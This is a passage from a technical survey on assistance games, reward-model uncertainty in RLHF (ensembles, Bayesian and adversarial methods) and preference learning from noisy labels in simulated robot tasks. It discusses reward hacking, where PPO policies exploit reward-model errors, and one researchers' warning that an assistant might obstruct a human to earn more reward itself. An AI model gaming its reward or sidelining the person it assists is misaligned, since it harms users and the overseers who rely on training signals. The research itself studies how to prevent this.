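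The set of possible goals must also include the right one. The thesis shows that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about can keep making mistakes indefinitely. In the office example, a robot that considers only paperclips and staples will never discover that the human wanted envelopes. Structured noise poses the same problem. A designer could correct for raters' preference for long answers by including it in the model of human behavior, but only after discovering it.

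Assistance games are hard to solve, too. General methods for two cooperating players with separate information take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an assistance game is easier because $\theta$ is the only private information. It reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single decision maker cannot see the full state of the world. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then cut the complexity by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be rational. Even so, according to Laidlaw and colleagues, experiments before theirs had fewer than 20 possible goals.

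*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first provably efficient algorithms for a person and an assistant to learn their strategies in a game that repeats over $T$ rounds. In each round the person has a goal, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the reward. Trying every pair of strategies is infeasible even in small games. With ten goals, ten human actions and ten assistant actions, the person has $10^{10}$ ways to match actions to goals and the assistant has $10^{10}$ ways to respond, which makes $10^{20}$ pairs.

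Over $T$ rounds, the new algorithms guarantee $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best pair's total reward, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. Cutting the shortfall per round to a tenth therefore takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the two sides agree in advance on how sequences of human actions map to assistant strategies, the shortfall grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, and the same reduction takes only 100 times as many rounds.

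Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share larger than 63% unless RP = NP. That equality would mean fast randomized algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

The guarantees assume that the person's goals don't change in response to what the assistant does, and that the assistant observes the true reward after every round. An RLHF policy has only the reward model's estimate.

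### PPO in a game with a hidden goal

Laidlaw and colleagues tested PPO on a much larger assistance game, set in a world based on Minecraft. A human player sees the plan of a house, and the assistant must help build it without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. More than $10^{400}$ goals are possible. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns both players 1 point, and each incorrect one loses them 1.

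Houses are regular enough that an assistant can infer a lot by watching. Some jobs, such as digging the foundation, require little knowledge of the plan, while adding the final decorations requires a lot.

For training, the researchers replaced the human with a network that imitates recorded players. They tested each assistant in 1,000 games, with houses that had not appeared in training:

| Assistant | House completed by the pair | Human actions | Share built by the assistant |
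|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, recurrent network (with memory) | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, no memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| Same, with reward only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| Same, with an extra loss that encourages correct blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

PPO can train an agent to build well when the agent can see the plan. The researchers' PPO-trained builder completed 96% of the house within five minutes, compared with 42% for human subjects.

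Laidlaw and colleagues believe PPO failed because it had to learn to predict the goal and to act on that prediction at the same time, from a very noisy reward. If an assistant's next block has probability $p$ of being correct, placing it has an expected reward of $2p-1$, which is positive only when $p$ is above one half. Early in training most blocks are wrong, so the policy mainly learns that building lowers its reward. It then builds little or nothing, which leaves it few chances to learn when building would raise the reward.

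The shared reward adds to the noise because it includes points for the human's blocks. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly. But the researchers warn that the setup is then no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the human from working so it could do the work itself.

AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network in AssistanceZero has four outputs:

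- a probability for each action the assistant could take next
- a forecast of the total reward still to come
- a probability for each type of block in every cell of the finished house
- a prediction of the human's next action.

The search uses the predictions about the house and the human to simulate the consequences of each possible move. The block probabilities explicitly represent uncertainty about the goal.

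Some of the lead AssistanceZero has may also come from a richer training signal than standard PPO gets. AssistanceZero's goal predictor learns from the actual plan, cell by cell, whereas PPO has only the points won and lost. The extra loss in the best PPO variant narrowed that difference without removing it.

The researchers then tested AssistanceZero with real people. Each participant built the same house five times, once for practice and then under four conditions in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human assistant, and with a network trained to imitate such an expert. The imitating network's training was roughly equivalent to a chatbot's pretraining and fine-tuning, and in simulation it built only about 3% of the house.

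Participants rated the imitating network's helpfulness at an average of 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break several others. The study did not include an assistant trained with PPO.

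### How far the Minecraft result applies to RLHF

In this experiment, PPO failed to learn to infer the goal, even though doing so would have increased its reward. The reward was the true one, calculated from the hidden plan without a preference model, so errors in a learned reward can't explain the failure.

Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test full RLHF because standard methods assume a single agent and raters would have had to compare individual actions. More than half of these actions are usually movements, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up.

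PPO has done better on other problems with hidden information. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the recurrent version because it had shown promise in a variety of such problems. In a much smaller assistance problem, where the assistant helps a simulated learner choose among slot machines, PPO found policies that worked, and a conventional POMDP solver confirmed that some were optimal. Pretraining also gives a language model knowledge of what people tend to want, so PPO doesn't have to train it to infer goals from the reward alone.

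Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a way to turn chatbot training into an assistance game. One language model would play a user with a task that the assistant can't see, and the two would talk for several turns. Another model, given the task, would then judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would therefore be rewarded for asking a question when it led to a better answer. PPO could in principle train the assistant this way, although the reward might again be too noisy.

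### The training algorithm and the trained network

The case against RLHF so far concerns the training algorithm, but the trained network interprets requests and picks responses. That network might keep probabilities over goals even though PPO doesn't. Similarly, natural selection can't plan ahead but produced animals that can. Training searches for a network that scores well, so if inferring what people want leads to higher scores, training will tend to favor networks that do it.

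AssistanceZero offers some support for this argument. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly, it built 27.3% of the house, about the same as with the search on. The search had helped train the network, which could then assist about as well without it.

The same argument weakens the case for assistance games as a way to make AI safe, which is why some researchers who admire the framework don't work on it. Training constrains only a network's behavior on the training inputs, and many different networks could behave identically on those inputs. Some might track what the user could want, and others might follow a rule of thumb.

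In the document example, one network might estimate the probability of each reading and ask a clarifying question when none reaches 95%. Another might ask one whenever the user pastes in two documents. If every ambiguous request in training involves two documents and every clear request involves one, both networks get the same score, whether they are trained with RLHF or in an assistance game.

The two networks behave differently on new requests. Suppose a user pastes in one document and writes "make it simpler", which could mean plainer words or less detail. The odds are again 60-40 and the stakes are the same as before. The first network asks and earns 9 points on average, while the second guesses and earns 2. Nobody knows how to guarantee that training will produce the first network, and a developer can't tell from the training scores which of the two they have.

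## The view that uncertainty can be built into the reward model

A less radical proposal keeps RLHF's two stages but changes the reward passed from the first to the second. If a reward model could also estimate how wrong its score might be, training could lower the reward for outputs with uncertain scores, and PPO would reinforce them less. Most work on this idea tries to prevent overoptimization, in which the reward-model score keeps rising while the true quality of the outputs falls.

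### Why PPO finds the reward model's mistakes

Random labeling errors average out where there are plenty of labels. But PPO keeps changing what the policy writes, sometimes until it is unlike anything raters have compared. The reward model has to extrapolate to score such text, so some scores are too low and others too high, and PPO pushes the policy toward the text with scores that are too high.

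Suppose every possible answer to a prompt deserves a score of 0, and the reward model scores them all correctly except one, which it scores 1. The starting model produces that answer once in a million attempts. The policy that exactly maximizes score minus KL penalty multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$, it produces the answer only about three times in a million. At $\beta = 0.1$, it does so in 2.2% of attempts, and at $\beta = 0.05$, in 99.8%. A test on a few thousand fresh comparisons would almost certainly have missed the error.

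Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) showed in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the loss in true reward for this kind of ideal policy grows exponentially with the size of the reward model's errors and with $1/\beta$. A larger KL penalty therefore reduces this loss, but it also limits improvements that the human data support well. With an estimate of uncertainty, developers could penalize only the outputs whose scores are doubtful.

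### Scoring with several reward models

The most common way to get such an estimate is to train an ensemble of several reward models on the same comparisons, each starting from different random settings. The models should give similar scores where the data are clear enough to determine them. Elsewhere, their scores depend on chance differences in training and tend to differ.

PPO still needs one number per response. With $k$ reward models giving scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$, there are three common ways to get it:

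$$R_{\text{mean}}=\bar r=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k r_i$$

$$R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i r_i$$

$$R_{\text{penalized}}=\bar r-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k (r_i-\bar r)^2$$

The last formula subtracts the variance of the scores, and $\lambda$ sets the price of disagreement. Suppose five reward models give one summary the scores 2, 2.1, 1.9, 2 and 2, and another summary 6, 1, 1, 0.5 and 4. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the combined scores are:

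| Rule | First summary | Second summary | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.5 | Second |
| Worst case | 1.9 | 0.5 | First |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 2.0 | 0.2 | First |

The second summary has the higher average only because two of the five models give it high scores. Its scores have a variance of 4.6, compared with 0.004 for the first, so any $\lambda$ above about 0.11 gives the first summary the higher penalized score. If the starting model is equally likely to write either summary and $\beta$ is 1, the optimal policy under the mean writes the second summary 1.6 times as often as the first. Under the variance penalty, it writes the first 6 times as often as the second.

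These rules work only if the models' scores are comparable. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't fix a zero point. If one model scored every response to a prompt 10 points lower than the others, the worst-case score would nearly always come from that model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with an extra training term that pulls the scores of each pair of responses toward a sum of zero.

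The variance penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a value of $\lambda$ that suits one ensemble may be too strict for another.

### The first test with PPO

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues ran the first study of ensembles as a defense against overoptimization in language models. They took their design from Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who had found that larger reward models and more data reduce overoptimization but don't remove it. In this design, a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgment, supplying the labels and later measuring the true quality of the policy's outputs.

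The gold model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on real human preferences. It labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. Five reward models, with 44 million parameters each in the main runs, were then trained on those labels. They differed only in the random seed, which changed the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers repeated the experiment with 25% of the labels flipped, because human raters disagree at about that rate.

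When PPO ran without a KL penalty, the worst-case and variance-penalized scores reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. In the runs with 25% of labels flipped, a single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and the resulting policy was significantly worse by the gold model's scores.

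The gold model also compared the finished policies prompt by prompt. The policy trained with the variance penalty beat those trained on a single reward model 60% of the time when the labels were clean and 63% when a quarter were wrong. Another run with 35% of labels flipped showed the same pattern.

The most direct evidence for the theory is how the variance of the reward models' scores changed during PPO training. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized the mean score, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$. PPO does move toward outputs on which the reward models disagree, and penalizing disagreement largely prevents this.

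Coste and colleagues also tested best-of-$n$ sampling without PPO, in which the starting model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The improvements over a single reward model were larger than with PPO, at around 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, and the two conservative scores showed no overoptimization even without a KL penalty. This test is easier because the output stays closer to the starting model. Choosing the best of 12,500 responses gives a KL divergence of about 8, while PPO runs reached values as high as 150, although the two figures come from different formulas.

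The best-of-$n$ runs also showed that developers can't rule out overoptimization by testing several reward models on held-out data and keeping the one with the lowest loss. The model with the highest loss did not lead to overoptimization, while others with lower losses did.

A higher gold score doesn't always mean a more accurate answer. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a PPO policy trained on a single reward model named Seattle-Tacoma, then repeated in sentence after sentence that it was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty avoided the repetition but placed the airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south of downtown.

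### When all the reward models make the same mistake

An ensemble can detect only the errors that differ between its members. Suppose each reward model's error has two independent parts, one shared by all the models and one of its own, each with a variance of 1. Averaging five models reduces the total error variance from 2 to 1.2, and averaging a thousand reduces it to just over 1. Averaging does not reduce the shared part, which also adds nothing to the disagreement that the penalty measures.

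Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved a general version of this. As the number $n$ of independently trained reward models in the ensemble grows, the ideal policy's true reward converges, at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, to what it would be if the policy were trained on the models' long-run average. The policy is optimal if that average is correct, but if the models share a bias, the policy will have it too.

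Structured noise is one source of shared errors. If raters favor long, padded answers, five reward models trained on their labels will all learn to prefer padding, and because they agree, there will be almost no penalty. Coste and colleagues' experiment couldn't reveal this problem, because the gold model's labels defined true quality and the flips were random.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data to look for shared errors. They pretrained five language models from scratch, identical except for the random seed, and turned each into five reward models. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test comparisons. But when PPO trained a policy on one of them, their scores for the policy's outputs increasingly differed, and the differences were greater between models from different pretraining runs.

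Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately also worked better than ensembles built from one pretrained model. They gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence, and true quality, as measured by a larger reward model, fell less often during PPO training. But pretraining several language models is expensive, and one advantage Coste and colleagues had claimed for their method was that it only requires fine-tuning copies of an existing model.

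Even separate pretraining left some errors in place:

- When the goal was helpfulness, lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human data. After PPO, they appeared in roughly half the outputs of the policy trained on the ensemble, and of the policies trained on three of its five members.
- When the goal was good summaries, the ensemble's policy roughly doubled the length of its summaries. Raters had preferred slightly longer ones, but nowhere near that long.
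- When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gives a summary fewer chances to be wrong.

The lists are the most worrying case, because the human data show no obvious preference for them. All the reward models seem to have extrapolated in the same direction from comparisons that didn't establish whether lists were better. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data, where PPO can take the policy.

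### Measuring distance from the data

If reward models can agree about text that none of them has seen before, it may be better to measure unfamiliarity directly. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, do this with a single reward model. Just before it produces a score, the network represents the prompt and response as a list of numbers, $e$, called an embedding. The final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The uncertainty of the score is

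$$U=b\sqrt{e^{\top}M^{-1}e},\qquad M=cI+\sum_j e_j e_j^{\top}$$

where the sum runs over all the responses in the preference data, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $b$ and $c$ are constants. Suppose the embedding has just two numbers, and $M$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the data contain many strong examples of the first feature and almost none of the second. A response with embedding $(1,0)$ then has an uncertainty of $0.1b$, and one with embedding $(0,1)$ has an uncertainty of $b$, ten times as large.

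In a test with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, this measure rose as PPO widened the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score. On Reddit summaries, it tracked the gap better than disagreement among three smaller reward models did.

This method partly answers Eisenstein and colleagues' objection, since an output far from the data gets a high uncertainty even if every reward model would score it highly. But it can't detect a bias learned from the data. For example, padded answers are common in preference data, so a new padded answer will get a low uncertainty. The method also relies on the embedding to separate familiar from unfamiliar text, and the theory behind the formula assumes an infinitely wide network.

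Zhang, Ton and colleagues also changed how PPO uses the uncertainty. If one plausible reward function scores two responses 4 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 4, taking the worst case for each response separately gives 0 and 0, although neither function gives both responses a 0. A policy that writes each response half the time earns an average of 2 whichever function is correct. Their method, AdvPO, therefore looks for the single set of final-layer weights, plausible given the data, under which the policy as a whole does worst. It compares the policy's average score with that of reference responses, such as good answers written by people, so that the policy has an acceptable standard to beat.

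GPT-4 and human judges compared the resulting policies on chatbot dialogues and Reddit summaries:

| AdvPO compared with | Dialogue: win / tie / loss | Summaries: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31% / 49% / 20% | 75% / 7% / 18% |
| PPO with the same reference responses | 35.5% / 39.5% / 25% | 55% / 6% / 39% |
| PPO with a penalized three-model ensemble | 43% / 26.5% / 30.5% | 77% / 3% / 20% |

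Much of AdvPO's lead over ordinary PPO on summaries probably comes from the reference responses, because the lead shrinks considerably when PPO also uses them. The remaining lead is better evidence that handling uncertainty helps.

### How much pessimism is enough

Training only on the worst case can make a policy too cautious to improve. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, mix it with an ordinary objective:

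$$J=w\,J_{\text{nominal}}+(1-w)\,J_{\text{worst}}$$

Here $J_{\text{nominal}}$ uses the most trusted reward estimate and $J_{\text{worst}}$ uses the lowest plausible one. At $w = 1$ this is standard RLHF.

They first show that the problem arises even with perfect raters. In a toy world with eight prompts and eight responses, each prompt has one correct response, and the data compare it with only two of the seven wrong ones. A reward model trained on these comparisons scored many of the other responses inaccurately, and PPO learned a flawed policy. After the researchers added three reward models trained from different seeds and set $w$ to 0.4, PPO found the best policy. The uncertainty here is purely epistemic, because it comes from missing comparisons.

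For the full-scale test, Yan and colleagues gave one reward model five output heads, each predicting a score and its margin of error. The score with the smallest margin served as the nominal reward. After 800 steps of PPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, average accuracy on a set of benchmarks was 2.4 percentage points higher than with standard RLHF at $w = 0.4$, and 2.0 points higher at $w = 0.6$. The differences were only 1.0 and 1.4 points after 200 steps, which fits the idea that damage from a flawed reward builds up over time. But these benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so they are indirect evidence of how well a policy does what people want.

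Yan and colleagues argue that pessimism is safer because taking the lowest of the five scores narrows the range of rewards. If every response received the same reward, PPO would have nothing to learn, and the KL penalty would keep the policy near its starting point. They tested this by replacing the five scores with random numbers. Performance fell most when PPO trained on a single random score, less when it trained on the lowest of five, and least when every reward was zero.

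Narrowing the range of scores can't be the whole explanation. The minimum of five independent random scores varies about 67% as much as a single score, while their average varies only 45% as much. If a narrow range were all that mattered, averaging should work better than taking the minimum, but in the experiments with real reward models it did worse and tended to reduce performance late in training. A more plausible reason is that an undeserved high score gives the policy something to exploit, which does more harm than losing one good answer among many to an undeserved low score.

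### Bayesian reward models

A Bayesian model keeps a probability distribution over the quantities it estimates, where an ordinary network keeps a single value for each. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, calculate the reward as

$$r=\sum_k \theta_k\Phi_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is how strongly a response shows hidden feature $k$, and $\Phi_k$ is how much that feature counts in general. The distribution over $\theta$ is meant to capture ambiguity in people's judgments, which is aleatoric uncertainty, and the distribution over $\Phi$ is meant to capture the model's epistemic uncertainty. Neither quantity can be negative, and training pushes most of them toward zero. The hope is that superficial features such as length will then lose their influence.

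There is some evidence that a Bayesian reward model is less biased towards long responses than a standard one. On a test set in which the worse responses are deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.49 for the standard model and 0.12 for the Bayesian one. Unlike an ensemble penalty, this approach could reduce a bias that every standard reward model would share.

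It also made the reward model more accurate when some labels were wrong. With 40,000 comparisons and 25% of the labels flipped, accuracy on fresh comparisons from the same source rose from 66.0% to 71.8%. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 67.6%, although it fell from 59.3% to 54.2% on the reasoning questions.

Duan and colleagues ran PPO, but with a reward model trained on a different dataset, and they report no flipped labels in that run. The experiments therefore don't show whether the Bayesian model protects a PPO policy from wrong labels. In a blind comparison of 50 pairs of answers, two experts preferred the trained policy to its starting model 51% of the time and the starting model 31% of the time. This suggests PPO helped, but without a matching comparison against a standard reward model, it is little evidence about the effect of the Bayesian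 model. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 67.5% to 75.0% for one policy, and nearly all of the gain came from a trivia test and a reading test. For a second policy, average accuracy barely changed, from 62.1% to 62.3%.

### Leaving out unreliable scores

A developer can also train only on the responses whose scores seem reliable. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) found that in programming tasks, very high and very low scores predicted correctness better than middling ones. Their method samples several responses to each prompt from the policy, ranks them by score, and gives PPO only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

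They chose this filter using $R^2$, the share of the variation in actual correctness that the scores explain. For the starting policy, $R^2$ rose from 0.89 with no filter to 0.95 when they kept only the best and worst responses. Some of that increase is automatic, because keeping the extremes spreads out the scores, which raises $R^2$ even if the errors are as large at the extremes as in the middle. Stronger evidence for the filter comes from PPO training, where it improved performance by 7.9% on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, and by 10.0% on harder problems from programming contests.

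In these programming tasks, high scores stayed informative even for a policy that had finished RLHF, with an $R^2$ of 0.95 after filtering. This supports keeping the highest-scoring responses, although doing so seems to contradict the reasoning behind ensembles, which is that unusually high scores are suspect. It would be harder to check whether high scores are informative for advice or essays, because no program can determine which responses are correct. Filtering can make learning more robust, but the system still has no measure of uncertainty for individual responses.

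### Sending disagreements to raters

A penalty keeps the policy away from outputs on which reward models disagree. Active querying, which the 2017 system used, sends those outputs to people to judge, and their judgments can resolve the disagreement.

It matters that the models disagree with each other, and not just that the result is hard to predict. If every model gives A a 50% chance of winning, one more vote won't show which model is right. If one model gives A a 90% chance and another gives it 10%, the vote will favor one of them. The expected information from a comparison is

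$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k H(p_i),\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p_i$ is the chance model $i$ gives to A, $\bar p$ is the average, and $H$ measures unpredictability in bits. The unanimous 50% predictions give 0 bits, and the split between 90% and 10% gives 0.53. Wrong labels reduce the value of asking. If 25% of answers are flipped, the two models should expect A to win 70% and 30% of recorded votes, and the information falls to 0.12 bits, less than a quarter as much.

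Active querying has the same weakness as the ensemble penalty. It never asks a question on which all the models agree, even if they are all wrong. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, describe this problem in robots that first learn from human demonstrations. Someone showing a robot how to carry a mug of coffee might keep it away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. The robot can then become confident that distance from people doesn't matter, and it wastes its first questions correcting that mistake.

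Merker and colleagues' method looks for features that the demonstrations taught poorly and resets the robot's belief about them to uncertain. The robot then asks about those features and tells the person which ones to consider when answering. In simulation, this new starting belief improved results by up to 30.8% over standard active querying when the robot could ask only a few questions. Merker and colleagues didn't use PPO, and query selection has had mixed results in other simulated robot tasks. But unlike an ensemble, their method can make the robot ask about something it was already confident about.

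A system could combine penalties with queries. While people label the outputs on which the reward models disagree, a penalty would keep the policy from exploiting those outputs' scores. The penalty would shrink as the reward models' scores converged. Coste and colleagues collected all their labels before PPO began, so they did not test whether ensembles help as much when reward models keep learning from new feedback.

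### Whether a cautious reward makes a cautious agent

An ensemble or a Bayesian reward model represents uncertainty during training, but PPO still trains the policy on a single score. The policy learns to avoid disputed responses in the same way as mediocre ones.

A penalty could still teach a policy to ask questions in some cases. Suppose the reward models disagree about how good a guess would be but agree that a clarifying question is acceptable. The penalty lowers the score of the guess, so PPO favors the question, and the policy learns to ask where the reward models lacked data.

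Disagreement among the reward models is often different from uncertainty about what the user wants. In the example of the two documents, guessing that the user meant the first was worth 2 points on average. With enough data on such requests, all five reward models could learn that average. Their scores would then be identical, so there would be no penalty, although the request would still be ambiguous and the policy would still shorten the wrong document 40% of the time.

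A developer could keep the uncertainty estimate running after training and have the chatbot ask a question whenever the estimate is high, though Zhang, Ton and colleagues used theirs only for training. The estimate would flag requests and responses that were unfamiliar to the reward model, so it might miss an ambiguous request that looks familiar, such as one to shorten one of two documents without saying which.

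## Tests with wrong labels in simulated control tasks

In theory, random labeling errors increase the number of comparisons an agent needs but do not change what it eventually learns. Simulated robots are well suited to testing this because a program can compute the true reward. Experimenters can mislabel as many comparisons as they like and still measure how well the robot performs.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark for this purpose and ran PPO on it. In two of its tasks, a two-legged robot called Walker and a four-legged one called Quadruped have to walk. In the other two, a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into a target area. A simulated teacher compares pairs of clips, each 25 or 50 time steps long. There are six teachers:

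| Teacher | How it labels a pair |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stochastic | Picks each clip with its Bradley-Terry probability, so it mostly errs on close pairs |
| Mistake | Picks the better clip, then reverses the label 10% of the time |
| Skip | Gives no label if neither clip earns much reward |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 10% less weight than the step after it |

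The Myopic teacher puts about 65% of the weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step clip. The thresholds for ties and skips rise as the robot improves. When the robot averages 20 points per clip, the Equal teacher treats differences of less than 2 points as ties, and the Skip teacher skips pairs in which neither clip earns at least 2 points.

Lee and colleagues compared two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is the 2017 method with PPO in place of its original algorithms. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which keeps learning from old experience, whereas PPO discards it after each round of updates. Whenever PEBBLE's reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates the rewards for everything the robot has done. To make the comparison fair, both algorithms began by exploring without feedback, and both sent the teacher the pairs on which three reward models disagreed most.

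The main measure was the normalized return, which is the agent's true return divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward. A value of 1 means that learning from comparisons worked as well as learning from the true reward. For the robot arm, the researchers used the success rate instead. They ran each experiment ten times and averaged the middle half of the results to keep a few very lucky or unlucky runs from dominating.

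### Ties help and hidden mistakes hurt

PEBBLE and PrefPPO both did fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers, and often did poorly with the Mistake and Stochastic teachers. PEBBLE beat PrefPPO on most tasks, especially those with the robot arm. On Quadruped, one of the harder tasks, the Equal and Skip teachers led to better results than the Oracle's perfect labels.

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, later ran PEBBLE with the same kinds of teacher and found a similar pattern. The first two columns show returns, with a maximum of 1,000, and the third shows how often a robot arm succeeded at hammering in a nail:

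| Teacher | Walker | Quadruped | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 | 620 | 37% |
| Equal | 931 | 743 | 53% |
| Skip | 904 | 776 | 55% |
| Myopic | 763 | 623 | 48% |

These are averages of only five runs that varied a lot, so any single difference could be due to chance. But ties and skips beat perfect labels on all three tasks. When 10% of the labels were wrong, PEBBLE's return on Walker was 749.

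A teacher who sometimes declines to choose can outperform the Oracle, which is always right. The Oracle gives the same label to a pair of clips worth 20.1 and 20.0 points as to a pair worth 40 and 5. In both cases the training loss keeps falling as the reward model widens the gap between its scores for the two clips. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, so the loss is lowest when the scores are equal. With ties, the reward model therefore learns something about the size of the difference as well as its direction. Skips remove pairs in which the robot does nothing useful, where a forced choice would teach distinctions that hardly matter.

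So ambiguous comparisons are useful if the teacher labels them as ties, while wrong labels that the learner can't tell from correct ones do harm. An interface with no button for a tie loses the information in ties. The simulated teachers have an advantage over people because they compute the true rewards, so their ties are always correct. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) points out that non-experts may not notice when two clips are nearly equivalent, and may pick one anyway.

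### Close calls and blunders

The Stochastic and Mistake teachers both give wrong labels, but the Stochastic teacher does so less often as the difference in value between the two clips grows. It picks the wrong clip about 5% of the time when the difference is 3 points, and about once in 22,000 comparisons when it is 10 points. The Mistake teacher is wrong 10% of the time however large the difference.

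The Stochastic teacher's labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. With enough of them, a reward model could recover the true differences in reward, whereas the Oracle's labels reveal only the order of the rewards.

No reward function can explain the Mistake teacher's labels. If a teacher prefers walking to standing still, and standing still to lying on the floor, each 90% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies that it should prefer walking to lying 98.8% of the time. The Mistake teacher prefers walking to lying only 90% of the time.

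Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) explain in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* that wrong labels on easy pairs also have an outsized effect on training. If the reward model scores one clip $d$ points above another, a label that contradicts this order changes the gap $e^d$ times as much as one that agrees with it. At a gap of 3, one wrong label offsets about 20 right ones. The Mistake teacher gives only nine right labels for every wrong one, so training shrinks a gap of this size.

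It is therefore surprising that the Stochastic teacher also hurt performance in B-Pref. The most likely reason is that its labels are informative only in large numbers, and the agents got at most 2,000 of them on the walking tasks. But a stochastic teacher also hurt performance on a button-pressing task in *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), where PEBBLE succeeded 71.8% of the time, compared with 99.3% for an agent trained on the true reward.

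An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that an agent can learn despite many labeling errors if most of them are on close calls. They used a small AI model that interprets images to compare pictures of a cart balancing a pole. It mislabeled 45.8% of the pairs, mostly ones in which the pole leaned at similar angles. The agent trained on its labels had a return of −201, where values closer to zero are better. An agent trained on labels with the same share flipped at random had a return of −2,237. But when a larger model mislabeled only 7% of pairs, the agent trained on its labels did worse (−158) than the one trained with random flips (−22). The researchers ran the larger models only once, so this reversal may not be reliable.

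### Choosing questions and softening labels

Lee and colleagues also tested two possible remedies, but only with PEBBLE.

On Quadruped, asking about pairs with uncertain predictions worked better than choosing pairs at random. Predictions counted as uncertain if several reward models disagreed or if one model's prediction was close to 50%. Choosing pairs to cover as wide a range of behavior as possible did not improve on random choice. The Equal teacher declared more ties on the uncertain pairs, but the robots still performed better, which is further evidence that ties are worth recording.

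Label smoothing didn't help much. The researchers replaced each label with a probability of 95% for the chosen clip and 5% for the other. On Walker, with the Mistake teacher and 500 labels, the gain was marginal. In tests with 30% of labels wrong, Cheng and colleagues also found no clear benefit. PEBBLE's return on Walker was 425 with smoothing and 431 without it, and on Quadruped it was 117 with smoothing and 125 without it.

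Lee and colleagues took the smoothing formula from earlier work that included the 2017 experiments. In those experiments, however, Christiano and colleagues softened the reward model's prediction and left the label unchanged, which widens the fitted score gap instead of narrowing it. These tests therefore don't show whether the 2017 correction would have helped.

### Filtering out suspect labels

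Cheng and colleagues designed RIME, an extension of PEBBLE, to find and remove wrong labels. It relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorize exceptions. If a partly trained reward model assigns a label a very low probability, the label may be wrong.

The measure of surprise is the training loss on that label, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. Suppose every correct label has a loss of at most $\rho$. The model then gives the right choice a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, so a reversed label has a loss of at least

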